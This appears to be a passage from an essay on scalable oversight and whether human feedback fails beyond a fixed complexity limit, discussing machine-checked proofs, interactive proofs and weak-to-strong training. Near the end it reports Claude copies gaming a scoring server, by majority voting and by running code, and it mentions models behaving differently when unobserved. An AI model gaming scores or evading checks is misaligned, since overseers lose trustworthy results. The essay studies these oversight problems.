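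Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles this satisfactorily. Safety engineers sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which may help when someone knows about the dependencies. An AI agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to combine, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can use those studies to predict the original findings. People would have fewer results to check and combine, but they would still have to decide what those results imply about whether the model is safe.

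## Is there a fixed level of complexity beyond which human feedback fails?

At the start of his 2023 talk, Leike drew a diagram of AI progress and task difficulty that sums up the case for a fixed limit. In it, AI systems can do harder tasks as they improve, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays level, because human brains don't improve with each new model. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI work passes that level. Casper and colleagues make much the same argument from limited human cognitive capacity.

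The level line in the diagram is a complexity ceiling, the hardest task on which a given evaluator's verdicts are still reliable. If it never moves and AI keeps improving, AI work must eventually pass it. But people who speak of a fixed limit can mean quite different claims:

- A person working alone can judge work only up to some level of complexity.
- People who use tools and share the work through institutions also have such a limit, and it does not rise as AI improves.
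- A model cannot learn to do better work than its human evaluators can judge.

If all of these assumptions are true, training on human feedback must stop working at some point. But if tools can keep raising the limit, developers can keep collecting accurate feedback. And if models can learn more than their evaluators know, the feedback does not have to be accurate on the hardest tasks. Leike did not think the limit had to stay fixed, and spent most of the talk on ways to raise it with AI assistance.

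### One person without help

Even a specialist working alone has a limit. Lance Fortnow has studied the theory of computation since the 1980s. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs in his field, although he had heard their authors give talks about them. In such cases he trusts the authors and "others who hopefully have read the paper".

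He also describes a proof that he could check but not understand. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. A better explanation made the same theorem understandable to him, so even one person's limit can change.

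### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can now reliably check proofs that nobody could read. Someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks the steps one at a time. The checker is weak in that it could not find an interesting proof by itself. But it doesn't make the mistakes that people make when they are tired or lose track of an argument, so a longer proof only takes more time to check.

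Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude took 11 days, working largely by itself, to write a proof that the software Lean could check. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person about 18 years of full-time work.

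Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for more than 160 years. The article reports that six checkers accepted the proof, which has 17.4 million lines of Lean, but that no person has read it or can explain why it works.

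Another AI proof, from October 2026, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a long list of conditions, each about three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. According to ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which needs roughly

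2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That fraction also shrinks to zero, so the machine-checked result is enough to refute ETH.

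Nobody could have confirmed by timing the algorithm that it is faster than trying every setting. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. On any puzzle that people could actually run, the algorithm would look no faster than trying every setting, so the proof is the only evidence that it is faster.

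### What people still have to read

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not whether that theorem is the intended one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares Lean to a calculator, which gets the arithmetic right even if the user types in the wrong equation.

A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for all positive integers a, b and c, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ fails for *every* integer n above 2. Suppose the Lean file states instead that it fails for *some* integer n above 2, which is true but easy to prove. If the equation fails for n = 3, the proof is done. Otherwise a³ + b³ = c³, so c is larger than both a and b. Then c⁴ = c × a³ + c × b³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and the equation fails for n = 4. Lean would rightly accept this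 proof, but the proof would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

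Checking the formal statements is much less work than checking the proofs. For one release of ten mathematical results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements instead of checking 249 pages. The statements may be hard to read, because each depends on definitions that the reader must also check. But mathematicians largely agree on what the definitions should be, so the task is still well defined.

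For ETH, Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the slower running time. Anthropic had published its own refutation and, according to Novaknown, warned in the documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". The company kept the file with the formal statement short so that a reader could check it.

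Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine that differed from the ordinary computer in their papers. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcement. On 6 November he reported further checks that closed the gap, using proofs written by Claude agents. But no proof can show that the formal definition of ETH matches the one in textbooks, and Toledo says this remains a matter of interpretation.

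In 2023, Leike hoped for a similar division of labour, in which machines would do all the cognitive work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. He thought that expressing preferences was itself very hard for complex tasks. Mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove, but nobody can yet formally state what makes an AI system safe or a wedding speech good. Wentworth had the same difficulty when asking which refrigerator was best for him.

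### Questioning a more powerful prover

Lean needs a complete proof to check. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990, shows that a weak checker can sometimes ask questions instead. The theorem concerns a prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier, who can only do quick calculations and toss coins. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince such a verifier of a right answer but almost never of a wrong one. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems would take the best known methods longer than the age of the universe. The theorem states that the two classes are the same, so the verifier can check answers it could never have worked out.

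The main trick is easiest to see with counting. Suppose there are two switches, x and y, and we want to count the settings where at least one is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, x + y − xy equals 1 for each of those settings and 0 when both are off. Adding up its values over all four settings gives the count, 3.

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 4. The verifier asks for a formula that adds up the expression over both values of y and leaves x open. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To support the false claim, the prover has to send a formula whose two values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.

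The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5. A switch has no position 5, but the formulas still work. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover is now committed to the claim that the expression adds up to 11 when x is 5. The verifier calculates the expression directly and gets 5 when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1. These add up to 6, so the prover was lying.

The verifier could have counted directly with two switches, but 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings. Checking the prover's answer still takes only 100 rounds of questions, one for each switch, and one calculation at the end. A false formula can agree with the true one at only a limited number of points, so when the verifier picks a number at random, the prover almost always has to defend another false claim in the next round. If a false formula agrees with the true one at no more than 1,000 points, and the verifier chooses from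 10³⁰ numbers, the chance that the verifier fails to catch a lie in 100 rounds is at most 100 × 1,000 / 10³⁰, or 1 in 10²⁵.

This rules out a general law that weak checkers can judge only problems they could nearly solve themselves. But the protocol works only if someone can write the problem as exact arithmetic, the verifier does the arithmetic without mistakes, and the prover can answer every question the verifier asks. An AI system that reached a good answer by something like intuition might not be able to answer them all.

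Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) gives an example of where the method stops working. By IP = PSPACE, the verifier can check anything a quantum computer can compute. But Bouland and colleagues constructed a black box, called an oracle, and when both the verifier and the quantum computer can consult it, the verifier can no longer check everything the quantum computer can do. The proof of IP = PSPACE fails here because it turns the whole computation into arithmetic, and nobody can do that with a box whose workings are hidden.

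Expert judgement on a fuzzy task is a bit like such a box, because an expert can say whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a larger one but cannot give a formula for relevance that a verifier could test at random points. This analogy doesn't prove that people cannot check fuzzy work, but it does mean that the theorem is no reason to think they can.

### Learning more than the labels contain

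Even if evaluators cannot judge the hardest work, a model might learn to do it from feedback on other work or from feedback that contains mistakes. Suppose a teacher marks sums and gets a random 20% of the marks wrong. A student who learns to add will disagree with those marks but get every sum right. If the teacher instead makes the same mistake whenever a sum involves carrying a digit, the student may learn that mistake as a rule.

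In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether large language models could outdo weak teachers in this way, with a small model standing in for people. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

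PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible score is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

On a range of language tasks, the larger models did better than the small models that taught them, even when trained with about 10,000 times as much computing power. But they barely outperformed their teachers at predicting which answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) calls this some evidence that RLHF will not keep working once models are smarter than their evaluators. He also warns that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

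Developers can also train on easy tasks, which people can judge, and hope that the model does well on harder ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers developers who can evaluate physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, that would be some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would also work for level 3.

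This evidence is weaker if level 3 needs a different skill, or if the model deliberately behaves differently where nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem in training AI agents on research that is easy to supervise. Developers would have to predict how well the agents would do on fuzzy research, because they could not evaluate that work directly.

### Claude's research on the problem

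In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported much better results than the early experiments. Two researchers first spent seven days improving four existing methods for training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Their best method had a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

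Each copy could run its own experiments and share its findings with the others. Several of their methods used the strong model's knowledge to find the teacher's likely mistakes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes one that reached 0.75. It rated a label as more reliable if examples that the strong model treated as similar had the same label, and it trained on only the best half.

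The result is strong evidence that a model's teacher doesn't set a fixed limit on what the model can learn. But Claude still depended on correct labels, even though it never saw them. It could submit as many sets of predictions as it liked, and the scoring server used the labels to calculate a PGR score for each, so Claude could keep whatever worked. That score couldn't be calculated for a task that nobody can judge.

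A fairer comparison is to develop a method on one task and use it on another. The researchers tried two of Claude's methods on maths and coding, adjusting only the settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. When they tried one of Claude's methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They think the gain may have been small because they used a simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

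Claude also tried to get a high score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. On coding questions, another ran the programs to see which were correct. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they understood what Claude had done. Anthropic warns that later models might produce an "alien science" that people find much harder to verify.

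Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are much less neat. Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, also used tasks with scores, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception and sycophancy.

### Hard fuzzy tasks

The evidence is less encouraging for tasks without such scores. In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning. If thinking for longer doesn't help a model pick the better of two wedding speeches, the model's reasoning may not help a person choose between them much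 either.

If he is right, the result provides little evidence about fuzzy tasks that do benefit from reasoning, such as planning a research programme. Researchers lack the reliable labels they would need to find out whether it applies to those tasks.

Leike is still optimistic because he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work, since they are experts in the field, and the model could then work out how to align its successors. People therefore wouldn't have to judge superhuman work themselves. He admits that models may struggle with research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. He suggests letting them try many ideas, keeping the most interesting findings, and having the models replicate those several times.

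Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied that this overlooks how science corrects its mistakes. Research groups work independently and make different errors, so they can catch each other's. Copies of one model may all make the same error, so replicating a result with more copies might not reveal it. In Anthropic's April experiment, copies of Claude without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas. The risk is similar, although those copies were choosing ideas rather than making the same mistakes.

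Pfau also argued that developers cannot check fuzzy judgements separately from the rest of the work. Writing a program for an experiment, for example, involves choices about how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. When a model does this work, people cannot practically check all of these choices. He expects errors in them to become more common as models move beyond human ability, because the models will have fewer human examples to learn from.

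Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice such errors and change the models' instructions. He thinks most small judgements matter little. He argued that developers can collect examples from human researchers for human-level research, but acknowledged that it is unclear how to go much further. Pfau answered that a model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may acquire research taste it cannot explain. People would then have to follow that taste without understanding it or give up much of the speed.

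Leike's plan depends on people being able to understand the research when it matters most. In January he could still write that researchers understood their models' outputs. By November, Claude had produced a mathematical proof that nobody could explain. The proof could be trusted because Lean had checked it, but no comparable tool exists for judging whether a research programme is heading in the right direction. Bowkis and colleagues describe human judgement on fuzzy tasks as systematically flawed. If they are right, even agreement among the people checking the research would be poor evidence that it is correct.

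Carlsmith uses string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, as an example. He doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the task into many parts and AI systems debated the difficult points. Expert string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory produced by an AI system.

He has no experiment to support this, and the example combines two problems. If an AI system wrote its calculations in Lean, a crowd worker could run the checker as well as a professor. But the worker could not tell whether the equations describe anything that matters to physicists, and that may be hard for the professor too.

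Someone who cannot judge a string theory textbook can still consider who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. It works less well for AI systems, because people usually have better evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work than that an AI system is. He also points out that developers need help to evaluate alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman string theory.

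Much of that research consists of experiments, and he thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science because they can test its predictions. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, which people have to judge mostly by reasoning. Their record there is much weaker, even though a philosophical argument may be far shorter than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

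### What else moves the limit

Complexity alone doesn't set the limit, because some work is easier to judge than other work that is equally complex. Most people could invent neither a champion chess program nor OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, but they can see that the chess program is strong by watching it win games. To judge the algorithm, they have to rely on a proof.

Whether human feedback fails also depends on how detailed it needs to be. Lean can reliably verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't show which ideas make the proof work. Verification is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but one who wants to adapt the proof to another problem may still have to understand its parts.

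Evaluators can also do much better with time. László Babai's fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. Proofs also become easier to judge as people rewrite them. According to Novaknown, the first version of OpenAI's ETH paper was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook (2026) described an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Developers who need a verdict on the day the work appears cannot wait for such improvements.

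Training a model can also change how easy its work is to judge, even when the task stays the same. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment with school maths problems in which one model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, another tried to convince it of wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As this training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became more accurate and needed less time. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions.

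The model that wrote the easier solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting a model work out the answer in its own way and then write a clear solution for the reader, but his team had not tried this.

Training a model for human approval can also lower the limit. In the programming experiment with human evaluators, people made more mistakes judging the model's output after RLHF, although the kind of task and the time allowed had not changed. The level line in Leike's diagram can therefore overstate what people can evaluate, even on tasks they used to judge fairly well. It can also understate it, because tools such as Lean let people check work far beyond what anyone could read.
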